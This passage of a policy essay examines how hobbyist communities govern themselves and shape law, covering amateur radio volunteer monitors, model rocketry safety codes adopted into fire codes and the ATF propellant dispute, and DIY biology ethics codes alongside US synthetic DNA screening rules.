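The FCC had dropped another safeguard the year before. ARRL's *Recent FCC Actions* records that in April 1996 the FCC removed its conflict-of-interest rules for examiners and coordinators to conform with a new telecommunications statute. The system clearly made examinations easier to get than when field offices held them a few days a year. It is harder to tell whether examinations became more or less honest, because the number of tests doesn't measure cheating.

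### Official Observers and Volunteer Monitors

Volunteers listened for bad behaviour on the air long before they set examinations. According to ARRL, the League's Official Observer programme had run for more than 85 years when it closed on 30 September 2019. *ARRL Official Observer Program Study Committee Final Report and Recommendations*, an internal review by Hollingsworth, Mileshosky and colleagues (2018), sets out the statutory basis the programme had for its last few decades.

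The 1982 statute lets the FCC use unpaid amateurs to detect improper amateur transmissions, pass on information the FCC needs for enforcement, and send advisory notices to people who seem to have broken a rule. These amateurs have no authority to punish anyone. The FCC may also use an amateur organisation to recruit and train the volunteers and screen their reports.

Under an agreement that the League and the FCC last amended in 1994, observers sent friendly reminders about minor breaches and complimentary notes to operators who behaved well. In serious cases they recorded the transmissions, noted times and frequencies, and sometimes located the station by direction-finding. FCC staff used this material to predict when an offender would be on the air, so that they could collect their own evidence. For many years the FCC had not used the observers' material directly as evidence.

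In 2019 the ARRL and the FCC replaced the observers with a smaller group called Volunteer Monitors. CQ Newsroom's *ARRL Seeking Volunteer Monitors* (2019) called the central handling of reports a significant change. The ARRL programme rules limit the number of monitors and their terms.

| | Official Observers | Volunteer Monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 744 in March 2017 | At most 250, and five in each ARRL section |
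| Who appoints them | The League's regional section managers | Headquarters staff, after an interview and training |
| Length of service | Often indefinite; four had served since 1975 or earlier | Up to three years, renewable |
| Who sends advisory notices | The observer | Headquarters |
| Who sees reports of serious breaches | The League and FCC staff | Headquarters, which decides what to refer to the FCC |
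| Identity | Known to the people they wrote to | Secret from the public |

Secrecy mattered because offenders had sometimes harassed observers. The review also recommended that nobody on the volunteer side contact a suspect. It recommended that monitors follow a repeat offender for a month or more to build a "patterned" record, because the FCC had made clear that it would not act on isolated breaches.

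The FCC promised little in return. Under the draft agreement attached to the 2018 review, any action on a report depended on available resources and the FCC's "sole and absolute discretion". Either side could end the arrangement at any time, and neither could enforce it in court. The League agreed to manage the volunteers' expectations. It has since told members, on its *Volunteer Monitor Program* page, that the FCC gives priority to cases the monitors develop and lets them bypass its online complaint system.

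### Enforcement since the 1990s

The League has complained for decades that the FCC did not do its part in enforcement. ARRL's *Enforcement said dismal* (1995) reports that the League told the agency that only a few amateur cases had needed prompt action, but that the FCC had not taken it "despite repeated (FCC) promises". Offenders often ignored or contested their fines. The League thought the proposed schedule of fines was reasonable and wanted the FCC to stop reducing fines and start collecting them.

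Enforcement picked up in 1998, when the FCC assigned it to one official, Riley Hollingsworth, and publicised his work. The League's 2017 briefing for the FCC, reproduced in the internal review, describes this period as a success and credits deterrence. Hollingsworth later chaired that review, so the judgement is not independent. Even active enforcement involved few cases. According to ARRL's *FCC Resumes Enforcement Actions* (2009), the first list from Hollingsworth's successor contained seven warning letters sent to individuals over about six weeks, and eleven letters to energy providers about radio interference.

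By 2017 the FCC had closed many of its field offices, and only about a quarter of observers had met their monthly duty to report over the previous three months. Hollingsworth and colleagues describe a "rather inactive, demoralized population" and blame the FCC's failure to follow up. But most of the coordinators they interviewed also complained that the League no longer had dedicated headquarters staff for the programme, and contact with volunteers had dropped sharply after the previous manager left. The loss of support from their own association may have discouraged volunteers as much as the lack of FCC enforcement.

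A quarter of 744 is 186, which is below the cap of 250, so the cap lost the League little active help. The League also recruited easily for the new programme. ARRL's *Window Closing on July 15 for Volunteer Monitor Program Applications* (2019) reported some 250 applications for about 150 places.

The monitors' output is easier to track than the observers'. According to ARRL's *January 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021), the monitors listened for 4,439 hours that month, and the League sent 11 advisory notices, five of them about people using frequencies outside their class of licence. Their monthly total reached 6,221 hours in October 2021, the highest up to then. ARRL's *November 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) also mentions one case that the programme referred to the FCC and two that the FCC referred to the programme.

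These numbers measure how much monitoring was done, but they cannot show whether amateurs behaved better. Nobody knows how many breaches the monitors missed, and more listening will turn up more breaches even if behaviour stays the same. The public record has also become less complete. By June 2026, the only monthly summary the League had posted for that year was January's.

### Whether volunteers need a sanction behind them

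For most amateurs, the answer seems to be no. The League told the FCC in 2017 that amateurs had a long history of scrupulous compliance and that very little enforcement was necessary, and the monitors' reports are consistent with that. Many of the people they contact made technical mistakes. In March 2021, for example, 21 operators in 14 states strayed over the edge of a voice band during a contest. Someone who did that by accident and values their standing among other amateurs will probably correct it after a polite letter.

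A few operators enjoy causing trouble, and letters don't work on them. They resemble the rancher in Ellickson's study who did not care what his neighbours thought. Such people are unusually visible on radio because one station can disrupt conversations across a continent. The League argued that each month without a penalty encourages both the offender and imitators, so enforcement could be rare but had to be quick and public. It insisted that the FCC commit to using the volunteers' work before the programme was rebuilt.

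The monitors' strongest results have come when the FCC used its control over licences. ARRL's *April 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report Released* (2021) describes a man in Quakertown, Pennsylvania, whose renewal application the FCC held up because of monitors' complaints. He withdrew the application and so lost the right to transmit. The League can also threaten licensees with the loss of their licences. ARRL's *August 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) mentions a final notice telling a licensee in Texas that his case was going to the FCC, which could revoke his licence or remove his voice privileges.

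A friendly notice from a volunteer may work partly because the recipient knows the FCC might write next. When ARRL's *New Volunteer Monitor Program is Up and Running* appeared, the programme had 30 open cases, five of them commendations, and had not yet needed to refer a violation to the FCC. Persuasion may have been enough, or people may have heard about the new agreement and taken the threat of FCC enforcement seriously. The 2019 reform changed the volunteers, their management and the FCC's promises at the same time, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

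People who transmit without a licence are even harder to reach, because they have no licence to lose and don't come into contact with the system through exams or renewals. The League asks amateurs to report them, but only the government can do more than send them a notice.

### The League's dominance and the protection of incumbents

The League alone runs the monitoring programme, though in 2017 its roughly 170,000 members made up less than a quarter of the more than 730,000 licensed amateurs. Monitors must be League members (ARRL, 2019), and League staff can dismiss them. An amateur who has fallen out with the League could reasonably worry about who is monitoring them. The FCC has also given the League smaller official roles. A 1996 FCC order describes a plan under which amateurs using the 219–220 MHz band must notify the League, which keeps the database of stations there.

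The examination system's design answers much of this objection. It has many coordinators, none of which may turn away candidates or examiners for not belonging to an association. The monitoring statute would allow a similar arrangement, since it permits the FCC to use any organisation of amateurs. Central control does help in monitoring, because it stops several volunteers from building a case against the same person. The League also has less power over outcomes than over appointments, because the FCC decides whether to act on what the League sends.

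The FCC has delegated other tasks too. In the 1997 order it created short special call signs for stations at festivals, anniversaries and similar events. Commenters couldn't agree on which events deserved one, so the FCC let each operator decide and invited volunteer organisations to run a shared database.

The second objection is that norms protect the people who were there first. A band plan reserves space for established uses, and someone with a new kind of signal has to fit in around them. The repeater rule protects established users more openly, since a newcomer without the coordinator's recommendation bears most of the burden of resolving interference.

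Licensed amateurs have also defended the entry requirements they had already met. In the 1990s the League asked the FCC to let people whose licences had lapsed return without retaking the examinations, and the FCC proposed to give them credit for tests they had passed. One supporter described a friend who had qualified in 1931, had accidentally let his licence lapse and now had difficulty taking examinations. Most commenters opposed the proposal, and one argued that anyone who cared could manage five minutes of paperwork every ten years. The FCC dropped the proposal but adopted a partial version in 2014. Someone whose top-class licence has expired now gets credit for the two harder papers and has to retake only the entry-level one.

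That dispute also counts against the claim that the League controls everything, since ordinary amateurs defeated its proposal. The best reply to the objection about band plans is that informal norms are easier to change than regulations. For example, the FCC's limits on data transmission protected old technology for years after many amateurs wanted the limits removed.

### Rule changes from 2023 to 2026

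Those limits capped the symbol rate, which is the number of times a data signal changes each second. In a proceeding that dated from 2016, the FCC (2023) replaced them on the shortwave bands with a bandwidth limit of 2.8 kHz, effective December 2023. Amateurs can now choose how fast to send data within that bandwidth. The FCC therefore set a fixed bandwidth limit for data, although it had refused to set one for voice in 2004. Amateurs still have to rely on band plans and good amateur practice to settle how faster data signals share space with Morse and other narrow signals.

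A second change gave amateurs more room to organise themselves in the 60-metre band, around 5 MHz. The FCC's *Amendment of the Commission’s Rules Regarding Implementation of the Final Acts* (2025) implemented an allocation that governments had agreed at a conference ten years earlier. It opened a continuous 15 kHz of spectrum, at about 9 watts of radiated power, where American amateurs had previously had to use separate fixed channels. A single-sideband voice signal takes up about 2.7 kHz, so only about five fit side by side, and users will have to agree among themselves which frequencies each will use. ARRL's *FCC Allocates 60-Meter World-Wide Amateur Band Approved at WRC-15* (2025) reported that the FCC had also granted the League's request to keep four of the old channels at 100 watts.

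The FCC removed some rules because they had fallen out of use. Its *Delete Delete Delete Removal of Obsolete Regulations* (2025) repealed about 396 provisions across its regulations in December, without first asking for comments, and amended the qualifications for examination coordinators. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) had an appendix of coordinator regions that the current rules omit. Coordinators still need a written agreement with the FCC and must still accept candidates who don't belong to an amateur organisation.

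## Adoption of model rocketry codes by reference

Many states took their model rocketry rules from hobbyists, through a private fire-safety code, whereas amateur radio volunteers help apply rules that the FCC writes. Flyers needed legal protection because many states treated model rocket motors, which are small tubes of burning propellant, as fireworks. *Model Rocket Standards and Use* is still in the "Fireworks" chapter of the California Code of Regulations.

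### From a signed pledge to a fire code

Early flyers signed their safety code as a promise. The *Safety Code* that the rocket manufacturer Estes revised in February 1970 ended with a signature line, and signers promised to launch within 30 degrees of vertical and never to use an explosive warhead. The National Association of Rocketry (NAR) had approved the text.

The National Association of Rocketry's *Model Rocket Safety Code* is still written in the first person. Its eleven rules limit a rocket to 1,500 grams, including at most 125 grams of propellant. Flyers promise to use only certified, commercially made motors, to wait 60 seconds after a misfire before letting anyone approach, and to keep people at least 15 feet away at launch, or 30 feet for larger motors.

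The rule about motors probably did most to make the hobby acceptable to fire officials, because it separated model rocketry from mixing propellant at home. An old New Jersey Department of Labor and Industry rule classed home-mixed propellants, home-built engines and rockets with substantial metal parts separately, as "amateur rocketry". One stated purpose of the NFPA's *Code for Model Rocketry* is to discourage people from making their own motors, and a teenager who can legally buy a tested motor has less reason to make one.

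The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) is a private organisation whose codes fire marshals use across the United States. Its code 1122 covers model rockets, 1127 covers larger "high-power" rockets, and 1125 covers the manufacture of motors for both. The National Association of Rocketry has a vote on the NFPA committee responsible for these codes. *Code for Model Rocketry* (2016) reprints the hobby's own safety code as an annex. The rocketry codes also have an annex containing a sample ordinance that local governments can use to adopt them.

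The National Association of Rocketry (NAR) and the NFPA influence each other's safety codes. According to the NAR's *Laws & Regulations*, its codes follow the NFPA's. But the NFPA (2008) revised its high-power code, including the distances for spectators, after the NAR had studied the hobby's safety. People outside the associations can also propose changes, though they may not succeed. At a committee meeting described in the NAR's *Unofficial Record of Change Proposals and their Disposition* (2010), a man from South Carolina asked for motor instructions in Spanish as well as English. The committee left that to manufacturers. It also turned down his proposal to test igniters because he had not supplied test criteria, but promised to study the idea.

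### How a hobby rule binds flyers in New Jersey

The ban on lighting a model rocket by hand shows how a hobbyist safety norm becomes law through adoption by reference. The New Jersey Department of Labor's *Model Rocketry Act and Regulations* sets out the state's part in that process.

1. The hobby rule: under the NAR code, flyers promise to use an electrical launch system and electrical igniters.
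2. The fire code: NFPA 1122 also requires electrical ignition from a distance, and prohibits the sale or use of fuses that people light with a hand-held flame.
3. The statute: New Jersey's legislature ordered the labor commissioner to make rules that "substantially comply" with NFPA 1122. It also banned any use of a model rocket that breaks those rules.
4. The regulation: the commissioner incorporated the 1994 edition of NFPA 1122 "and subsequent amendments thereto".
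5. Enforcement: the labor department can impose a $100 penalty for each violation. The accused person has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the department can sue for an unpaid penalty.

Someone in New Jersey who lights a model rocket's fuse with a match breaks both the hobby's safety pledge and state law. Losing insurance cover could cost a NAR member far more than $100.

New Jersey also added its own rules. The NFPA codes have no minimum age for flying model rockets, but the state requires buyers aged 14 to 17 to have a parent's written consent and limits them to smaller motors. Children of 12 and 13 may fly only in a supervised educational programme.

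Most states adopt the rocketry codes indirectly, through a general fire code that cites them. *states that have adopted nfpa 1122 1125 1127*, a forum post by shockie B, quotes the clause in one such code, the International Fire Code, that requires the storage, handling and use of rockets to conform to NFPA 1122, 1125 and 1127. The National Association of Rocketry lists 46 states where general fire codes have this effect. That count may be too high, since the forum post reports statewide adoption in only 15 states and local adoption in many others. However, the post is undated, and more states may have adopted a code since.

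### Certification of motors and flyers

Both hobby and fire codes require certified motors, so whoever certifies them largely controls what people can fly. The NFPA codes allow certification by any "approved testing laboratory or national user organization". In most of the country, only the NAR and the Tripoli Rocketry Association can certify motors, and each accepts the other's certifications. California's fire marshal runs a separate testing programme.

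New Jersey's statute requires the labor commissioner to certify every model rocket before anyone sells or uses it. The commissioner's regulation treats any NAR-certified rocket as certified by the state. The NAR's published programme certifies motors and users, not whole rockets, so a rocket presumably qualifies through its motor's certification. New Jersey has in effect combined incorporation by reference with delegation to the NAR.

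Testers fire sample motors on the ground and compare the results with limits in NFPA 1125. In 2010 the committee agreed on tests for motors whose parachute delay the user can adjust. Such a model rocket motor would need at least nine firings, with three at the longest delay, three at the shortest and three at one in between. A high-power motor would need three in total.

The associations have a possible conflict of interest because they represent flyers, test the products flyers want and vote on the limits. At the same meeting, the committee considered NAR tests in which a few high-power motors had reached or nearly reached the maximum casing temperature of 200°C, and it raised the limit for larger motors to 220°C. A metallurgist whom the NAR had asked to check the aluminium concluded that less than an hour at about 225°C would do the casing no lasting structural harm. This gave the change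 a technical basis, although it could look like relaxing a standard to save the products.

High-power flyers must also be certified, and NFPA 1127 enforces this through dealers, who may sell the most powerful motors only to adults whom a national organisation has certified. Applicants must show that they can handle, store and use such motors competently. Unlike volunteer examiners in amateur radio, the NAR and Tripoli grant the certification themselves.

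The restriction only works if dealers know which motors it covers. In 2010, 34 of the 63 certified motors in the "G" power class counted as high-power, but dealers could not tell from the packaging which ones did. The committee agreed to require a label.

### Old editions and automatic updates

States often cite editions that the NFPA replaced long ago. As of March 2024, the Connecticut Administrative Code's *Adopted standard* cites the 1997 edition of NFPA 1122 and the 1995 edition of NFPA 1127. Maine's rule, *16- 219 C.M.R. ch. 25, § 3*, cites the 2008 edition of NFPA 1122. In California, the regulation in the fireworks chapter relies on parts of the 1987 edition, while the statute defining a model rocket refers to the 2013 edition. The NFPA's current edition is dated 2026.

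The edition of the high-power code that Connecticut adopted predates the 2008 changes to spectator distances. According to Connecticut Statutes' *Regulation of rockets*, the legislature amended the underlying law several times between 2009 and 2013, yet the old editions remained in the regulation. This probably does little harm to NAR members, who have to follow the association's current code anyway, but a flyer outside the associations may have only the old edition to go by.

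New Jersey avoided this by adopting future amendments automatically. But that lets a private committee change what is legal in the state without a vote by legislators or a decision by the labor commissioner. Voters cannot remove the committee's members, some of whom represent the hobby. Section 12519 of the California Health and Safety Code is a compromise. It accepts the 2013 edition "or a more recent edition as adopted by the State Fire Marshal", so the law can keep up with the code, but a public official has to approve each new edition. California relies on the 1987 edition elsewhere, which suggests that approval can take a long time.

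### Paying to read the law

The NFPA sells its codes. One dealer listed the model rocketry code (NFPA, 2026) at $165, and another listed the 23-page *Code for High Power Rocketry* (NFPA, 2025) at about €137. New Jersey's regulation refers readers to the US Government Printing Office for copies, although the NFPA, a private body, publishes the code. The cost has affected how hobbyists write their own rules. The Tripoli Rocketry Association's *Tripoli Unified Safety Code* (2024) meets or exceeds the NFPA requirements for commercial motors "without forcing our members or Prefects to have a current copy".

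In 2013, the NFPA and two other standards bodies also sued Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit group, for copyright infringement, as the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc* (2023) explains. The group had posted free copies of hundreds of standards that governments had incorporated into law. The standards bodies won at first, but the appeals court sent the case back for more facts in 2018. According to the U.S. Copyright Office (2023), the trial court then examined the standards one by one. It found that posting a standard was infringement unless a law had incorporated it, in which case posting it was fair use, a defence to copyright claims.

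The standards bodies appealed, and in September 2023 the D.C. Circuit ruled against them, holding that non-commercial copying of standards "as incorporated by reference into law" was fair use. The ruling ended the case in Public Resource's favour, but it does not bind other federal appeals courts.

The ruling gives rocket flyers only limited help. It protects volunteers who post a code, but does not require the NFPA or a state to publish one. A non-profit could probably post the 1997 edition that Connecticut made law, but it would have a weaker defence for posting the 2026 edition, which has more current safety advice, if no government had adopted it.

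### The dispute over rocket propellant

State adoption of the codes did not settle how federal agencies would treat the hobby, though some accommodated it. The federal aviation rules in eCFR's *Definitions* use the same limits of 125 and 1,500 grams as the NAR code, and people can fly rockets within those limits without prior approval from the FAA. In 2010 the NFPA committee changed its propellant limit for adults' motors to match the FAA's.

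The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal explosives law, was much less accommodating. According to ATF (2009), one purpose of the 1970 explosives statute is to reduce the dangers of misuse and insecure storage. A code mostly about building and launching rockets safely does little to address theft or misuse.

In 2000, the National Association of Rocketry and the Tripoli Rocketry Association sued the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) over its regulation of ammonium perchlorate composite propellant, a common fuel in hobby motors. The propellant had been on the federal list of explosives since 1971, but the agency had not intended to regulate toy rockets. In 1994, ATF told a manufacturer that its exemption covered only assembled motors with no more than 62.5 grams of propellant. Anyone buying larger motors or reload kits faced federal rules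 on permits and storage.

FindLaw reproduces the 2006 appeal ruling in *Tripoli Rocketry Association, Inc. v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives* (ATF). The statute defines an explosive as something whose main or common purpose is to "function by explosion". ATF counted both detonation and deflagration, a slower reaction that is still "much faster" than ordinary burning, as explosion. It had cited a textbook that measured ordinary burning in millimetres per second and deflagration in metres per second. But an encyclopedia in the agency's record gave speeds of 3.81 to 101.6 millimetres per second for compounds containing the rocket propellant in dispute. The rocketry associations pointed out that even the highest figure was about a tenth of a metre per second.

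Against the hobbyists, ATF had also quoted a handbook from the NFPA, which publishes the hobby's own legal code. The handbook defined a propellant as an explosive material that normally deflagrates. The judges were unconvinced because nothing in the record showed that all propellants burn at similar speeds. They ruled that ATF had never explained where deflagration began, and sent the decision back. They did not find that the propellant was harmless or that the encyclopedia's compounds matched those in hobby motors.

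ATF reaffirmed its classification later that year. On 16 March 2009, Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cancelled the classification in *Tripoli Rocketry Association, Inc. v. Bureau of Alcohol Tobacco & Firearms* (2009). Walton found that the agency had dismissed, without explanation, evidence that the propellant could burn more slowly than ATF's own threshold. He could have left the classification in force while ATF tried again, but declined to do so because the associations had already waited nine years and he saw no serious threat to public safety.

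ATF's *Open Letter to All Federal Explosives Licensees and Permittees* (2009) confirmed that people no longer needed a federal permit to buy or transport the propellant, or motors that contained no other regulated material. Police Magazine's *ATF Releases Explosive Materials List* (2010) reported that the next annual list of explosives omitted the propellant. Igniters and some black-powder motors remained under federal control.

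The associations won because ATF had explained its rule badly. States had adopted the associations' safety codes, but that gave the associations no defence against the federal rule. Walton noted that the agency could still write a better-reasoned rule or ask Congress to classify the propellant as an explosive.

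## Law made around the community in DIY biology

States were able to adopt the model rocketry codes because they set weights, distances and test limits that an inspector can check. Amateur biologists wrote codes of ethics in 2011, but the codes' entire rule on safety was "Adopt safe practices". No legislature seems to have given these codes legal force. Lawmakers have instead regulated the kits that hobbyists buy and, increasingly, the sale of synthetic DNA. The companies that make the DNA had their own safety norm, which is now becoming law.

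### Two codes of ethics and an advice service

DIY biologists do experiments outside universities, companies and research institutes, in shared labs or at home. *Make your own laboratory* (2025), a comparative study of their workspaces, traces the movement to large American cities in the early 2000s. Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell started its best-known website, DIYbio.org, around 2009. According to the site's *Safety* page, one aim was to establish good practice before many people took up the hobby, as radio and rocket hobbyists had done in theirs.

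DIYbio.org held two congresses in 2011 to draft a code of ethics, which it calls "aspirational" on its *Code of Ethics* page. Delegates from five European countries met in London in May, and members of North American groups met in San Francisco in July. The *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from North American Congress* (2011) has seven principles, and the *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from European Congress* (2011) has ten. Five subjects appear in both: open access, transparency, education, safety and peaceful purposes.

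The North American and European codes use identical wording on safety. The North Americans wrote that biotechnology "should only" serve peaceful purposes, while the Europeans wrote "must only". The North Americans also included a line on respecting the environment and another praising tinkering. The Europeans put more emphasis on restraint. Their members were to admit what they did not know, answer other people's concerns honestly, respect living things and remain accountable for upholding the code, though the delegates did not say to whom.

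Neither code has been formally revised since 2011. DIYbio.org invites readers to "adopt, adapt & remix" their own version. This suits a movement influenced by open-source software, but a legislature would need one particular text to cite.

A later document was even less like a set of rules, because it phrased its twelve ethical principles as questions. The Global Community Bio Summit, a community conference, adopted it in 2019. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023) quotes the principle on safety, which begins "How do we embrace safe practices within unconventional contexts?"

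Amateurs with practical questions could get more useful answers from Ask a Biosafety Expert, a free service staffed by volunteer safety professionals. DIYbio.org launched it in January 2013 with the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. The service ran for several years but ended because of the cost of liability insurance, and DIYbio.org largely stopped operating in 2018. Insurance had strengthened the model flyers' code, but the Academy of Model Aeronautics was a large association with dues-paying members, while DIYbio.org was mainly a website and a message board.

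### Rules inside community labs

Community labs had more detailed rules and could enforce them. Their paying members share equipment, and their directors can turn people away, much as a flying club can. BioCurious, in California, requires members to submit every project to its safety group and to declare materials before bringing them in. It bans injecting substances into people and requires genetically modified material to stay in the lab that made it. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) adds that everyone who works in the BioCurious wet lab must take a safety orientation, whatever their qualifications, and that a committee can change or reject an experiment.

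The Scientist's *DIYbio low risk high potential* reports that Genspace, a community lab in Brooklyn, also recruited a board of outside advisers from academia, government and industry in December 2011 to answer safety questions.

Most community labs allow only Biosafety Level 1 work, which poses no significant risk to people or the environment. At least one Californian lab allows Level 2, which can involve moderate hazards. The levels are official categories, so the labs borrowed their most important safety rule from government guidance. The *Community Biology Biosafety Handbook*, a 260-page online manual that community safety leaders launched in 2020, also depended on government guidance. It recommended that each lab appoint someone to screen projects, with a committee and outside experts for difficult cases. But it gave no specific advice on the newer gene-editing methods, partly because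 no government agency had published any.

The FBI also raided basement labs in 2004 and 2008 because agents suspected they held dangerous chemicals. The bureau later switched to sending observers to meetings and organising conferences that included safety training. Some labs now tell agents about their events and experiments.

The best figures on where amateurs work are old. *Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013) reported the Wilson Center's survey of the community, the first of its kind, which drew 359 replies between January and March 2013, 82% of them from the United States. Of the 305 people counted by workplace, 46% used a community lab, 35% a hackerspace (a shared workshop, often for electronics), 28% an academic, corporate or government lab, and 26% their home. Many used more than one, and only 8% worked exclusively at home.

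Grushkin and colleagues concluded that 92% of DIY biologists worked in group spaces, where other people would notice anything dangerous. But that figure includes people who also worked at home, and about a quarter of respondents did some or all of their experiments where no lab's rules applied.

The 8% figure is probably too low as well. Vice's *For the most part DIY biologists are not working on creating pandemics* noted that the survey's respondents came from the community's message boards, and that its lead author, Daniel Grushkin, had founded Genspace. Someone who works alone and avoids other amateurs is unlikely to have seen the survey.

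Respondents were less hostile to regulation than their reputation suggested. Three-quarters opposed additional government oversight at the time, but 43% thought there should be some in the future. Some of them wanted the same treatment as professional labs, and others wanted the government to regulate organisms and equipment instead of people.

Sundaram (2021) argues in *Biosafety in DIY‐bio laboratories* that debates about regulating the hobby tend to ignore how much oversight its labs already have. Sundaram asks whether an unregulated lab must be unsafe and whether regulation necessarily makes a lab safer. The Wilson Center's figures on workplaces cannot answer either question because they do not measure how often something goes wrong.

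### Licences, kits and self-injection

In Europe, the law on genetic modification already covered hobbyists. *Safe-by-Design* (2017), an article on responsibility for new technologies, notes that open labs typically need the same permissions as regular ones. German law prohibits gene editing outside licensed laboratories. When gene-editing kits went on sale online, the country's consumer-protection office warned in early 2017 that using one at home could break that law. The office did not need a new rule. Lawmakers had written the existing one for professionals about two decades before the European code of 2011, so the code had no influence on it.

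American law has more gaps. The National Institutes of Health oversees research only if the project or its institution has federal funding. The Environmental Protection Agency's powers over modified microbes mostly cover commercial work. In 2013 a group of Californians raised almost $500,000 from the public to develop a glowing plant, and offered seeds to more than 6,000 backers. The method the group planned to use put the seeds outside federal oversight, so people could have planted them anywhere in the country. The relevant line in the North American code, "Respect the environment", did not make clear whether the group should mail the seeds.

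In 2017 Josiah Zayner, whose company The Odin sells gene-editing kits, finally prompted American officials to act by injecting himself on a livestream with DNA meant to make his muscles grow. The injection did not work. Later that year, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, stated that selling gene therapies for self-administration, or kits for making them, was illegal without its approval.

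The FDA's statement was about sales, and the agency has much less power over what people do to themselves. It lacks authority over treatments that people make without products from interstate commerce, and its inspectors might need a warrant to enter a home. As of 2023 it had taken no enforcement action against individual experimenters.

California's legislature responded to Zayner in 2019 by unanimously passing a law of its own. The law bans the sale of a "gene therapy kit" unless the package carries a warning that the kit is not for self-administration. Mehlman and colleagues call this the only state law specifically about this kind of experimentation. They also cite a report in *MIT Technology Review* that no product then on sale met the law's definition of a kit.

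BioCurious's ban on injections is stricter than the California law, which leaves buyers free to ignore the label. California did not build on community rules like this one, but the displacement is mild because labs can keep their own rules. A label might discourage a curious hobbyist, but it would probably do less to deter someone who is seriously ill. Zettler, Guerrini and Sherkow (2019) worried that patients would give up effective treatment for a cheaper, unproven DIY one. The community's handbook addresses this problem more directly by advising labs to ignore requests for treatment, decline them with compassion, or refer the person to professionals.

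### How DNA suppliers became a chokepoint

Most biologists, professional or amateur, order synthetic DNA from specialist companies. In 2002 a geneticist at Stony Brook University recreated poliovirus from material he had ordered online, which showed how dangerous this trade could be. Companies later began checking their customers' identities and whether orders contained sequences from dangerous organisms.

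This makes the supplier a chokepoint. The government cannot easily find everyone who might misuse DNA, but it can find the companies that sell it. The websites that host open-weight AI models may be a chokepoint of the same kind. Sentinel Bio's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes synthetic DNA as an outstanding example of a chokepoint. Sentinel Bio is a biosecurity organisation whose goals include having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030.

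The companies acted voluntarily, but partly in response to requests from the US government. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, and some other suppliers agreed to ship only to valid business addresses, not to homes or post office boxes. The rule was hard on honest people who worked at home. It was also easy to evade, since experimenters told researchers that suppliers did not check whether the business at an address was real.

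George Church, a Harvard geneticist, has proposed licensing amateur synthetic biologists. Mehlman and colleagues suggest that a consortium of community labs could issue licences to buyers, much as volunteers run amateur radio examinations. A supplier could then judge a hobbyist by training instead of by address. Delegating licensing in this way would give the community a role in the supplier system that it has never had.

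### From voluntary screening to a condition of funding

The US government took up the suppliers' practice in stages. The Department of Health and Human Services released a preliminary version of its *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* in 2009 and issued the guidance itself in 2010. The table shows how the measures have changed since then.

| Year | Measure | Who has to act | Penalty |
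|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Health department guidance | Suppliers of one common form of synthetic DNA | None |
| 2023 | Revised guidance | Suppliers of all synthetic DNA and RNA, makers of machines that produce it, and customers | None |
| 2024 | White House framework | Researchers with federal life-science funding, who must buy from suppliers that declare they comply | Risk to funding |
| 2026 | National policy | The same researchers, who must buy from suppliers on an official list | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility |
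| Pending | Senate bill S. 3741 | Anyone who sells synthetic DNA or the machines to US buyers | Up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company |

The revised guidance also covered more kinds of sequence. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the department's preparedness office, explains that suppliers previously looked for sequences unique to pathogens and toxins the government regulated. The office now recommends that suppliers look for any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, as soon as that is practical.

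Screening acquired legal consequences in April 2024, when the White House made it a condition of federal life-science funding, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes. Congress did not have to pass a law, because the government was setting terms for its own money. Researchers would probably have to start checking their suppliers on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

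Nine days after that date, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, but the order did not reject screening. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of wider screening, points out that the order also called for enforcement and a strategy to cover buyers without federal funding.

### The rules in late 2026

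The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the policy's requirements. Suppliers that want to be on the official list must screen orders with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The requirements take effect in phases and will apply in full from October 2027.

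The biggest change is that suppliers can no longer simply vouch for themselves. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organisations, explains that the 2024 framework relied on suppliers' own declarations, whereas under the new system NIST sets the standards and verifies the screeners. NIST will also test screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so institutions have a strong reason to supervise their staff.

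The policy doesn't cover people who pay for their own experiments, including most of those who originally alarmed newspapers and legislators. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, but they don't have to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

Biosecurity experts found other weaknesses in the policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on *Science* magazine's coverage. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but warned that a buyer could divide an order among several suppliers. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time.

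Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins raised the problem of benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own lab. Grushkin and colleagues had warned in 2013 that such machines might one day let people bypass DNA suppliers. Under the new policy, a machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy therefore relies on manufacturers to enforce screening. But Gronvall noted that the requirement covers only new machines, and that manufacturers may, but need not, offer to buy back or exchange old ones.

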